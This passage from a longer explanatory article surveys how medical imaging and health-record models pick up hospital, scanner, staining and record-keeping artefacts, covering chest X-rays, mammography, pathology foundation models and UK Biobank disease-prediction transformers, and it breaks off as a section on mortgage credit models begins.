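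The first network failed because its inputs changed, much as the Boston mortality models failed when heart rate was recorded under a new item number. Unlike at Mount Sinai, the machine could not serve as a clue to the diagnosis, because every set of images was half COVID-19 and half healthy, and the network was trained on only one type of machine. Balancing the rates of disease between machines, which helped with pneumonia, would not have prevented this failure.

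### Chest X-ray models in 2026

Current foundation models still carry these traces. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 public image models, some trained on medical images and others on ordinary ones. The researchers applied the models to 20,000 chest X-rays from three American health systems and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's representation as input, to predict where each image came from.

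The probe identified the manufacturer, out of 15, with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for always choosing the most common one. It identified the institution, out of 37, with 46.6% accuracy, compared with 20.3% for always choosing the most common one. The second result is far below the near-perfect recognition of hospitals reported in 2018, but this task was harder because it involved many more institutions and the researchers did not train the underlying models to recognise them. Institutions in the same health system may also share machines and image processing, which would make them harder to tell apart.

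The team also measured how much the models agreed about which X-rays resembled each other. An image's source dataset accounted for 48% of the variation in that agreement, and the 14 medical findings accounted for 10%. Both results show that information about the source is available in these models, as it is in models of tissue slides, but they do not prove that a diagnosis built on the models would use it.

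*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) found similar traces in models that link X-rays to written reports. The evidence is weaker because the dataset had no verified hospital labels, so the study used its file organisation as a substitute. The method that removed most of this information also reduced accuracy on the medical task the most. Removing the traces may not help at a new hospital either. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026), training a model to hide the site made the site harder to predict, but improved pneumonia detection elsewhere only in some cases.

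### When a hospital replaces its scanner

The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies compared places and machines rather than periods. In the hip and knee data, the year could be predicted from the X-rays, so practice or patients had changed in some visible way, but the hip study did not test its model on later years. The effect of a new scanner on these models must therefore be partly inferred.

If Mount Sinai bought machines whose images looked like those from NIH, the joint pneumonia model would probably treat its patients as NIH patients and predict far too little pneumonia. If only some wards got the new machines, the model would also rank patients there below equally ill patients on other wards. The hip model would lose much of its accuracy if the hospital installed one type of scanner everywhere, since the scanner would no longer indicate the kind of patient being examined. The Adelaide model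 seems safer, though nobody has shown that it works with images from an unfamiliar machine. If one of the knee study's centres changed its equipment, the model might predict that its patients eat like those at another centre.

Within the second hospital, the COVID-19 model's AUROC was 0.237 lower on GE images than on Fujifilm images. This is close to a direct test of changing machines, so a hospital that replaced Fujifilm machines with GE ones could expect a large drop in AUROC on the first day.

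*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI system that decides which women to recall for further examination, using images from a British regional breast screening programme between April 2016 and March 2019. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, the share of women that the AI would have recalled roughly tripled. The researchers had to set a separate recall threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled 91.4% of the women whose cancers the programme had found at screening.

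A hospital could miss such a failure if it checked only AUROC. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) shows that new hardware or software can change the measures that matter in the clinic even when AUROC holds steady, and proposes an automatic way to recalibrate the predictions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system needed its threshold recalibrated when hospitals ran it on live cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care.

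Software upgrades are also easier to overlook than a new machine. *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025) found several software versions in use across the United Kingdom for each model of mammography machine. An AI supplier may have trained its system on images from versions that clinics no longer use. According to the survey, a change may take time to show its effect on an AI system. A tripling of recalls would be obvious within weeks, but a drop in cancers detected could go unnoticed for much longer, because a screening service learns about a missed cancer only when someone finds it later.

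## The medical centre in models of tissue slides

An X-ray machine images the patient directly, but a pathology laboratory has to preserve, slice and stain tissue before scanning it, and laboratories do each of these steps differently. A model trained to detect cancer on slides can therefore learn to recognise how a laboratory prepares its slides, as well as the make of its scanner.

### From tissue to image

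Laboratory staff either freeze the tissue or fix it in formalin and embed it in paraffin, and each method leaves its own artefacts. They then cut the tissue into thin sections, which vary in thickness, and stain them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most other structures pink. The exact colours depend on the recipe and on how long the tissue spends in each stain. A scanner then produces a very large digital image, and scanners differ in colour response, resolution and file compression.

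Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, used slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. For six types of cancer, they trained a network to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given patients' clinical details instead of images averaged only 0.623, so differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of this success. Standardising the slides' colours made the hospital harder to identify, but AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every standardisation method.

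Howard and colleagues also simulated a hospital signature, using slides from 69 breast cancer patients at a single hospital. They picked 23 slides at random and gave them an artificial staining fault. When all 23 had the fault, a network identified them perfectly, and converting the images to greyscale lowered its AUROC only to 0.934. Because these scores resemble those for real hospitals, they concluded that slide processing accounts for most of the signature.

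### Keeping hospitals apart

Patient outcomes in TCGA also differed between hospitals. Of the hospitals with at least 20 breast cancer slides, only two had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. A model that recognises the hospital therefore has some information about the prognosis.

To find out how much such clues matter, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of testing. In both, they divided the patients into three groups, trained a model on two and tested it on the third, repeating this until each group had served as the test set. The ordinary method spreads each hospital's patients across the groups. The proposed remedy, *preserved-site cross-validation*, puts all of a hospital's patients in the same group, so the model is never trained on patients from a hospital in the test set. An optimisation procedure assigns hospitals to groups so that the outcome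 is about equally common in each. The table gives AUROC for four of the 58 characteristics they tested.

| What the model predicted | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mutation in the gene RHOA, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous tumour type, bowel cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

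The average fall across all 58 characteristics was 0.069. The models could predict 56 of them better than chance when hospitals were mixed, but could no longer do so for 20 of those 56 when hospitals were kept apart.

A lower score does not prove that the model used the hospital as a shortcut, because slides from an unfamiliar laboratory may be harder to read. But scores hardly fell for characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade in kidney cancer. If unfamiliar slides were the main problem, those scores should have fallen too.

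Keeping hospitals apart can hide a real biological association that occurs at only one hospital. Some mutations were also so rare that their scores may have changed by chance. Like any test across places, this method cannot show what happens when a training hospital changes its own procedures.

### Foundation models and nearest neighbours

Most slide models now start from a foundation model, which turns each small patch of the slide into a representation. A smaller model, trained for the task, then combines these representations into one prediction. Developers usually train the foundation model without diagnoses or hospital names, but its representations still contain information about which hospital the slide came from.

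Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of these models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them (*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*). According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, the hospital a tissue sample came from could be identified from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy.

Finding the hospital with a probe does not show how prominent it is in the representation. The *robustness index* addresses this by looking at which patches a model places close together. Take a tumour patch from hospital A and find its ten nearest neighbours in two invented models:

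| Neighbouring patch | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 | 5 |
| Tumour, hospital B | 3 | 1 |
| Normal tissue, hospital A | 1 | 3 |
| Normal tissue, hospital B | 1 | 1 |

In both models, a majority vote among the neighbours gives the right tissue and the right hospital. The index ignores neighbours that match the patch on both counts or on neither, because they cannot show which similarity brought them close. It compares the other two kinds:

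Robustness index = Σ SO / Σ (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same biology from another centre, OS is the number with different biology from the same centre, and the sums run over all patches. For this patch alone, the index is 3/4 = 0.75 in the first model and 1/4 = 0.25 in the second. A score above 0.5 means that neighbours share a patch's biology more often than its centre.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced the index as a ratio with a break-even point of 1. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues' 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on the later scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

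### Robustness margins

The index can leave out most of the data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, applied it to 20,400 lymph-node patches from two hospitals, counting 11 neighbours per patch. Depending on the model, only 10–46% of patches contributed to the score, because the rest had only neighbours that the index excludes.

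Their alternative searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest patches of each informative kind, then compares average distances:

Margin = (d<sub>OS</sub> − d<sub>SO</sub>) / (d<sub>OS</sub> + d<sub>SO</sub>)

If a tumour patch is on average 0.2 away from tumour patches from the other hospital and 0.3 away from normal patches from the same hospital, its margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The margin is positive when biology dominates and negative when the centre does. Because every patch gets a margin, the measure can also identify patches that a model handles poorly even though it does well on average.

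On the lymph-node patches, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 across 20 pathology models and was positive for 13 of them. Even the best model by this measure, Virchow2, had a margin of zero or less for 12.9% of patches. A model trained on ordinary photographs had a median of 0.05, higher than 11 of the pathology models, although it was slightly worse than all 20 at recognising tumours. Training on tissue slides had evidently made some models better at recognising both tumours and the medical centre a slide came from.

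Grisi and colleagues then examined four models that represent a whole slide at once. They used 1,000 prostate biopsies, half benign and half cancerous, with each half split equally between two centres. In a larger set of 3,000 biopsies, each was labelled benign or given one of five cancer grades. The accuracies in the table come from a vote among each slide's nearest neighbours, and guessing would give 0.5.

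| Model | Accuracy, cancer | Accuracy, centre | Median margin, cancer or benign | Median margin, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.968 | 0.987 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| MOOZY | 0.971 | 0.995 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| TITAN | 0.915 | 1.000 | −0.30 | −0.39 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.716 | 0.995 | −0.41 | −0.47 |

The centre was almost perfectly recognisable in all four models, and biology dominated only in PRISM. With the finer grades, the centre dominated in every model. Neighbouring grades of cancer can look much alike, so differences in staining might easily outweigh the differences between grades. But the second test also used different biopsies and a different evaluation design, and Grisi and colleagues do not attribute the change to the finer labels alone. MOOZY may also have had an advantage, because its training data included the collection the biopsies came from.

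### From representation to prediction

A classifier gains little from using the centre if disease is equally common at every centre in its training data, as the pneumonia experiment with balanced rates suggested. Researchers can vary the link between centre and label to test whether the classifier uses the centre when doing so does help.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested how a link between centre and label in the training slides affects classifiers. They used six foundation models and four sets of slides, each from two centres. They measured the link with Cramér's V, which is 0 when centre and label are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. If half the slides are malignant and half come from each centre, a V of 0.5 means that 75% of the malignant slides come from one centre and 75% of the benign ones from the other. The researchers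 trained classifiers at five values of V from 0 to 1, keeping the number of training slides fixed. They always tested on slides in which centre and label were unrelated, so a classifier that relied on the centre would lose accuracy.

Their score is the area under the curve of accuracy against V, which amounts to an average accuracy over all strengths of the link. Guessing scores 50%. The first five columns of results use attention pooling, which averages the patches using learned weights. The last column uses TransMIL, a transformer-based pooling method that relates patches to one another before combining them.

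| Foundation model | Skin | Lymph node | Breast | Lung | Average, attention | Average, TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| KAIKO | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 |

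CONCH and KEEP were the most robust on the breast and lung slides, while most of the other classifiers got much worse as the link grew stronger. Both models learned from images paired with text, which may have directed them towards features that pathologists describe. The centre was also less prominent in their representations than in those of the other four models.

KEEP nevertheless had the lowest score on lymph nodes with attention pooling. The score combines accuracy and robustness, so KEEP may have relied on the centre or may have been poor at finding the cancer. The breast result also needs some caution, because that set contained only 39 slides of the rarer tumour type.

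Attention pooling did better than TransMIL for five of the six models, by an average of 1.2 points across all six. Some individual differences were much larger. CONCH scored 79.1 on lymph nodes with attention pooling and 66.2 with TransMIL, while KEEP scored 5.6 points higher on skin with TransMIL. Neither method therefore protects dependably.

The final classifier also affected accuracy in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025). With the foundation model GPFM, attention pooling identified skin tumour types with 80.9% accuracy. A simpler method, which compared each slide's average representation with the average for each tumour type, reached 62.1%. Virchow2 gave the most accurate classifiers with both methods, although three of the eight models tested separated slides from the two hospitals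 less.

The skin results in the table are the clearest evidence that a foundation model can encode the medical centre without its classifiers relying on it heavily. Of the six foundation models, KAIKO encoded the centre most strongly, yet its classifiers averaged 82.8% on skin, compared with 61.7% on breast. Presumably the signs of malignancy on the skin slides were easier to learn than the hospital's signature.

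Grisi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their prostate models. Averaged over all strengths of the link, MOOZY lost 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy, PRISM 7.8%, TITAN 18.9% and Prov-GigaPath 24.5%. A probe for the centre would have given all four nearly the same score. The margin was more informative, since among the 20 patch-level models, those with higher margins consistently lost less accuracy. The margin measures susceptibility, but whether a particular classifier uses the centre still depends on its training data.

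Developers can make the centre less prominent in a model's representations. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that further training raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their performance on medical tasks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports values close to 0.9. Carretero and colleagues had less success correcting the representations after training. When they applied ComBat, which removes differences in average and spread between centres, scores fell in 34 of 48 combinations of model, pooling method and dataset.

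### A new scanner or stain

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five machines. They trained classifiers on TCGA slides, using 13 pathology foundation models and one model trained on ordinary photographs, and compared the predictions for each slide.

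AUROC was mostly similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so a hospital that replaced its scanner might have to reset its threshold, as with the mammography systems. Buying another scanner of the same model would be much safer, since predictions from two such machines in the study agreed almost perfectly.

The size of the problem depends on the foundation model. Thiringer and colleagues matched each slide's representation from one scanner to the nearest representation from another. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the nearest match was the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5, a successor to CONCH, but 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, by contrast, cites a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the amount of training data in Kömen and colleagues' benchmark. More data may improve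 robustness on average without ensuring that any particular model is robust.

Some models give similar results when the scanner changes. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three models graded the same prostate biopsies from three scanners. Most slides received the same grade each time, and most of the others moved by one grade. Older models could do much worse when the scanner changed. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) tested models that find dividing cells, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cells and false alarms. The average score was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when the training images came from one other scanner.

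These studies mainly concern changes in the image. A new scanner could do more harm to a classifier that had learned to associate centres with diagnoses, as the joint pneumonia model had. If the hospital that supplied most of the malignant slides bought the other hospital's type of scanner, the classifier would probably underestimate the chance of cancer in that hospital's patients. BIFOLD describes an error of this kind with no change of scanner, in which a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

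The closest evidence on new staining protocols is a simulation by Howard and colleagues, in which a network recognised the altered stain perfectly. A model could therefore detect a change of stain at one hospital as easily as a change of hospital. If the hospital began to receive more advanced cancers at about the same time, a model retrained on its whole archive could learn to associate the new colours with advanced disease. A tester could check for this by treating the slides from before and after the change as if they came from two hospitals, and keeping them apart in training and testing.

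## Data sources and filled-in dates in disease-history models

A disease history that contains only diagnoses and dates has no artefacts from stains or scanners, but it still depends on how an organisation compiled it. Diagnoses may be missing because nobody obtained the records that contain them, and some dates are estimates. Researchers have found that both problems affect models trained on UK Biobank, the volunteer study in which blood tests revealed many unrecorded illnesses.

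### Predicting the next diagnosis

A *transformer* is the type of neural network used in language models. It takes a sequence of *tokens*, usually words or parts of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Every layer of the network updates a token's numbers with information from the other tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. A language model uses the result to predict the next word.

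Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a transformer on diagnoses instead of words. Each token in their model, Delphi-2M, is a three-character ICD-10 code, such as E11 for type 2 diabetes, together with the person's age when the code first appeared in their records. Death is also a token. The model takes sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking as inputs but does not predict them. Healthy people can go decades without a diagnosis, so the researchers added "no event" tokens at random, on average one every five years, to let the model update its predictions as people age.

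Delphi-2M predicts when the next event will happen as well as what it will be. For each possible event i, it outputs a rate λ<sub>i</sub>. The probability that event j comes next is

P(next event is j) = λ<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub>

and the average wait for the next event is 1 / Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub>. If only two events were possible, with rates of 0.03 and 0.01 a year, the first would be the next event with a probability of 75%, and the average wait would be 25 years.

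The researchers trained the model on the histories of 402,799 UK Biobank participants up to mid-2020. It has about 2.2 million parameters, which is tiny compared with most language models. Among 100,639 other participants, its AUROC for the next diagnosis averaged about 0.76 across diseases when people were compared with others of the same sex and similar age. The average fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The model predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as routine risk scores did, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single HbA1c blood test.

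### Gaps in the records

UK Biobank compiles diagnoses from family doctors, hospitals, cancer and death registers, and interviews with the participants. According to UK Biobank's *First Occurrence of Health Outcomes Defined by 3-character ICD10 code* (2019), family doctors' records were available for about 45% of participants. For the rest, conditions that only family doctors record are missing, and others appear late, when a hospital records them.

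An invented example shows what a model can learn from such gaps. Suppose that 60% of people have had back pain, 10% will develop migraine, the two are medically unrelated, and only family doctors record them. If a participant's history includes back pain, UK Biobank must have their family doctor's records, so the chance that a migraine will be recorded is 10%. If the history does not include back pain, the chance that UK Biobank has those records is about 25%, and the chance of a recorded migraine drops to 2.5%. Because the availability of the doctor's records is a confounder, a model that predicts migraine four times as often for the first participant matches the records, even though both participants are equally likely to develop it.

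In Delphi-2M, a diagnosis had more influence on predictions of diseases from the same data source than on others. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people whose history included other hospital records. For septicaemia, a severe blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, they were eight times higher. The researchers never gave the model the source of a diagnosis, but it could infer the source because some diagnoses come almost entirely from one place.

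Some of the association is probably real. People who have been in hospital have often been seriously ill, which makes septicaemia more likely, and a hospital stay gives doctors a chance to find other diseases. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of the associations may reflect true disease clusters or routes to diagnosis, but conclude that others are artefacts of incomplete data. The tenfold and eightfold ratios combine real associations and artefacts. Repeating the comparison among people with complete records from every source would give a better estimate of how much is real.

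In *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk* (Borfitz, 2025), Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the model's developers, says the source patterns help it predict within UK Biobank but might be a problem elsewhere. The model's average AUROC was 0.69 on diagnoses from mid-2021 to mid-2022, but testing on later years would not necessarily reveal these patterns, because participants without family doctors' records before 2020 presumably still lacked them.

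The researchers did correct for one effect of data collection. Everyone in UK Biobank was alive at enrolment, so the data contain no earlier deaths. Staff also recorded smoking, drinking and body mass index at enrolment. A model could therefore have learned that the risk of death jumps once someone's smoking status is on record, whether or not they smoke. To prevent this, the researchers shifted the dates of these entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened the effects of smoking, drinking and weight that the model learned.

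### The test in Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model, without retraining it, to 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the equivalent British test. The model therefore kept about 89% of its advantage over chance, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5. Diseases that were easy to predict in Britain also tended to be easy to predict in Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76. Moritz Gerstung, another of the developers, said in Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop* that the model could therefore make somewhat reliable predictions in other national health systems.

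This is good evidence that most of what the model uses to rank people is not specific to UK Biobank. If its accuracy had come mainly from gaps in the British data, that accuracy should have fallen much further in the Danish data. The loss of 0.02 is not a clean estimate of the harm from those gaps, because the Danish data lacked smoking, drinking and body mass index, and the researchers had to convert older diagnoses from a previous coding system.

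But the Danish diagnoses came from a hospital register, so the test provides little evidence about how the model handles histories that mix several sources in a new way. A model that predicts more hospital diagnoses after the first one could rank Danes quite well, since people who have been in hospital are more likely to return. Its predicted rates might still be wrong. If nearly every Danish history consists of hospital diagnoses, the model could raise its predictions for nearly everyone, which would hardly affect AUROC. Peter Bannister, a healthcare expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI model is capable of predicting the risk* (2025), also noted that both datasets are biased in age, ethnicity and healthcare outcomes.

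### Splitting a representation into features

Shmatko and colleagues found the source effects by comparing Delphi-2M's predictions. In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects inside a similar model, trained on 5.1 million first diagnoses from 502,383 UK Biobank participants. Their model is about the same size as Delphi-2M but has two layers instead of twelve, and it fills in missing diagnoses instead of forecasting new ones. During training, the researchers hid or altered some of the codes in each history, and the model had to recover them from the events before and after. The model received the calendar date of every event, including the hidden ones, but not the source of the record.

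Each layer of this model represents an event as 256 numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because a pattern such as "reflux in a patient who also has gastritis" can be spread over many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a much larger set. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of 256 numbers, and an activation, which is the amount of that direction in the sum.

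Two equations describe the method. Let h be the model's representation after rescaling to a standard length:

u = W<sub>E</sub>(h − b<sub>D</sub>) + b<sub>E</sub>, with z<sub>f</sub> = u<sub>f</sub> if u<sub>f</sub> > θ<sub>f</sub>, and 0 otherwise

ĥ = W<sub>D</sub>z + b<sub>D</sub>

The first equation scores how well the representation matches each feature f, and sets the activation z<sub>f</sub> to zero unless the score exceeds that feature's threshold θ<sub>f</sub>. The second adds up the directions of the active features, which are the columns of W<sub>D</sub>, to get an approximation ĥ of the original. The b terms are fixed offsets. Training adjusts these numbers to make ĥ close to h, while penalising the use of many features at once and features that never activate.

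The penalty matters because there are more features than numbers to reconstruct, so the same representation can be written in several ways. Suppose the representation is (1.2, 1.6) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The representation equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it also equals twice the third. The penalty favours the version with one feature. If the third direction corresponds to a pattern that recurs in the data, the researcher has a single feature to inspect.

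Antal and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer, each with 4,096 features. Of the 8,192 features, 7,712 were *live*, meaning they activated at least once. On average, 15 were active per token in the first layer and 21 in the second. The reconstructions captured over 99.7% of the variation in the representations. When the researchers replaced the original representations with these reconstructions, the model's top prediction stayed the same in about 98% of cases.

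Other sparse autoencoders have lost more information. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied the method to a larger model of health records and then predicted deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records in MIMIC-IV. A simple classifier scored 0.914 with the original representations, 0.864 with counts of the recorded events, and 0.836 with the sparse features. A search through features can therefore miss some of the information in a model.

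### Observed and expected context

Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the events on which it activates. This can mislead them when the events are diagnoses. For example, if people usually report hay fever themselves, any feature that activates on hay fever will seem to detect self-reports. Antal and colleagues therefore compared each feature's context with the context expected from its diagnoses alone.

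Suppose the context of interest is the source of the record, and b is one source, such as self-report. The observed share P<sub>f</sub>(b) is the fraction of feature f's total activation that falls on events from that source. The expected share is

Q<sub>f</sub>(b) = Σ<sub>t</sub> π<sub>ft</sub> · B<sub>t</sub>(b)

Here π<sub>ft</sub> is the fraction of the feature's activation that falls on diagnosis t, and B<sub>t</sub>(b) is the fraction of diagnosis t events in the whole cohort that come from source b.

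Suppose 80% of a feature's activation is on asthma and 20% is on hay fever. If participants reported 30% of all asthma diagnoses and 50% of all hay fever diagnoses themselves, the expected share of self-reports is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 34%. The mix of diseases would explain an observed share of 35%, but a share of 95% would mean that the feature responds to something correlated with self-reporting.

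The researchers summarised the gap across all categories as

½ Σ<sub>b</sub> |P<sub>f</sub>(b) − Q<sub>f</sub>(b)|

which is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. In the example with 95%, it is 0.61. They then subtracted the gap that chance alone would produce, since a feature that activates only a few times will rarely match its expected context exactly.

One real feature had 98.6% of its activation on acid reflux. Patients who also had gastritis or duodenitis in their records accounted for 99.6% of its activation, compared with the 31.2% expected from the diagnoses alone. The feature therefore represents reflux in patients who also have one of these diagnoses. Even features that looked like plain markers of one diagnosis could be selective. Among 2,037 of these, 12.2% differed from the expected timing or demographics by more than 0.10.

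The comparison adjusts only for the diagnosis, so other explanations remain. A feature that responds to diagnoses from the 1960s might also show an excess of self-reports, because few electronic records go back that far. The researchers had to change the input to find out what a feature responds to.

### The 1 July feature

One feature in the first layer had 98.6% of its activation on self-reported events, and these were heavily concentrated on 1 July. No disease clusters on a single date like this; the pattern comes from how UK Biobank stores what participants remember.

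At UK Biobank assessment centres, participants told a nurse about their diagnoses and gave either the year or their age at the time. UK Biobank stores a year as its midpoint, so "1970" becomes 1970.5, which converts to a date at the start of July. It stores an age as that age plus six months, which gives dates spread over the whole year. The field for these estimates has about 1.4 million entries from 397,076 participants.

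An estimate can even replace an accurate date, because UK Biobank takes the earliest date from any source as the first occurrence of a disease. Suppose a family doctor diagnosed asthma in September 2005 and the patient later told the nurse "2005". The patient's answer is dated to the middle of the year, which is earlier than September, so the model receives a diagnosis in July. UK Biobank warns that the earliest date may not be the most reliable.

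Antal and colleagues tested the feature by editing the dates in participants' histories and rerunning the model. The feature stopped activating when they moved events that had activated it from 1 July to 15 June, and it activated in 90.6% of the edited cases when they moved other events to 1 July. The table compares these results with those for two other features they tested in the same way.

| Feature | Edit to active events | Still active | Edit to inactive events | Became active |
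|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled-in date | Moved to 15 June | 0% | Moved to 1 July | 90.6% |
| Asthma in spring | Moved to February | 74.2% | Moved to April | 80.5% |
| Appendicitis before 30 | Moved to age 60 | 0% | Moved to age 20 | 96.1% |

The edits changed only the date, so the feature responds to the date. It can mark self-reports because UK Biobank assigns 1 July to a self-reported diagnosis when the participant gives only a year. Only about one in 365 accurately dated diagnoses would fall on 1 July by chance, so nearly all 1 July dates are estimates. The feature presumably misses most participants who gave their age instead of a year.

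The asthma feature also depends on the calendar, but it may well reflect the disease, since pollen can make asthma worse in spring. The model's representations don't distinguish a real seasonal pattern from an artefact of how dates are stored. Antal and colleagues could tell them apart because they knew how UK Biobank had produced the dates. A researcher without that knowledge might have looked for a medical reason why so many illnesses are recorded as beginning in July.

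### Would the same features appear again?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so retraining it can produce different features. Antal and colleagues trained theirs three times on the same model. The three runs produced a total of 18,802 features with at least 100 activations. Of these, 53.0% had a match in at least one other run, and 36.8% had a match in both of the others.

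The 53% figure includes each recurring feature two or three times but each one-off feature only once. When the researchers grouped matching features and counted each group once, only 29.9% of 12,597 groups appeared in at least two runs. Sainsbury and colleagues found that 21% of features recurred in their model, though they used a different definition of a match. One reason for such differences is *feature splitting*, in which an autoencoder divides a broad pattern into several narrow ones. *Glyph* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to several kinds of clinical data, reports that a standard sparse autoencoder tends to produce only the narrow patterns.

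The 1 July feature appeared in all three runs, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one autoencoder. But the researchers did not retrain the underlying model for this test, and another model might represent the same dates differently.

### Does the feature affect predictions?

Nobody has tested whether the 1 July feature changes the model's predictions. Antal and colleagues *steered* three medical features, but not this one, by adding or subtracting each feature's direction in the model's representation and measuring the effect on its output. Adding the directions for asthma, reflux and appendicitis raised the model's scores for those diseases, even at events where the hidden diagnosis was something else. The date edits could also have shown whether the 1 July feature affects predictions, but the researchers measured only whether it activated.

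Learning the feature would improve the model's score on UK Biobank. When a diagnosis was hidden in training, its date remained visible, and a date of 1 July suggested that the participant had reported the diagnosis. According to Shmatko and colleagues, self-reports contain mostly common diseases, while septicaemia and heart attacks come mainly from hospitals. A disease like asthma would therefore be a better guess than septicaemia for a hidden diagnosis dated 1 July.

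In trials with larger versions of the model, dates improved the predictions. The prediction error was 3.79 with neither age nor dates, 3.51 with age and 3.34 with dates. The histories include the date of birth, so a model given dates can also calculate age. The further improvement from 3.51 to 3.34 must come from other information in the dates. It could reflect seasons, changes in diagnosis over the decades or filled-in dates, which the trials did not separate.

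I expect the 1 July feature to do little harm in a hospital database with accurate dates, because it would rarely activate there. The risk is greater if another organisation fills in unknown dates with 1 July for a different reason, for example when it imports old hospital records. The model might then treat serious hospital diagnoses as if patients had reported them from memory.

There is more direct evidence that other recording features contribute to a prediction. Antal and colleagues built a classifier on the model's representations to identify treatment-resistant depression, which they defined by repeated changes of antidepressant. Because the autoencoder's reconstruction is a weighted sum, they could rewrite the classifier's score exactly as a sum over features. The ten features they chose to show included anxiety and obesity. They also included one for diagnoses recorded mainly by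 family doctors, which lowered the score, and one for events dated between 1997 and 2005, which raised it.

The feature for family doctors' records had the third-largest weight of the ten, although it appeared in only one of the three autoencoder runs. These weights do not show that the classifier would fail elsewhere. It was already weak, with an AUROC of 0.643, and the researchers did not test it without the recording features. Dates and sources might also carry real information about depression, since prescribing habits changed over those years and more frequent visits give patients more chances to switch drugs.

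## Mortgage lending and credit records

A lender's records show repayment only for loans the lender granted. A credit model therefore learns how approved borrowers behave. If lenders change how they choose borrowers, the model's predictions can become wrong even though applicants' files look the same.

The best-documented case is the American subprime mortgage market, which served people with recent credit problems. The models used to predict defaults in this market badly underestimated losses in the crisis that began in 2007. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argued in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that this was partly because lenders had begun to sell most of their loans.

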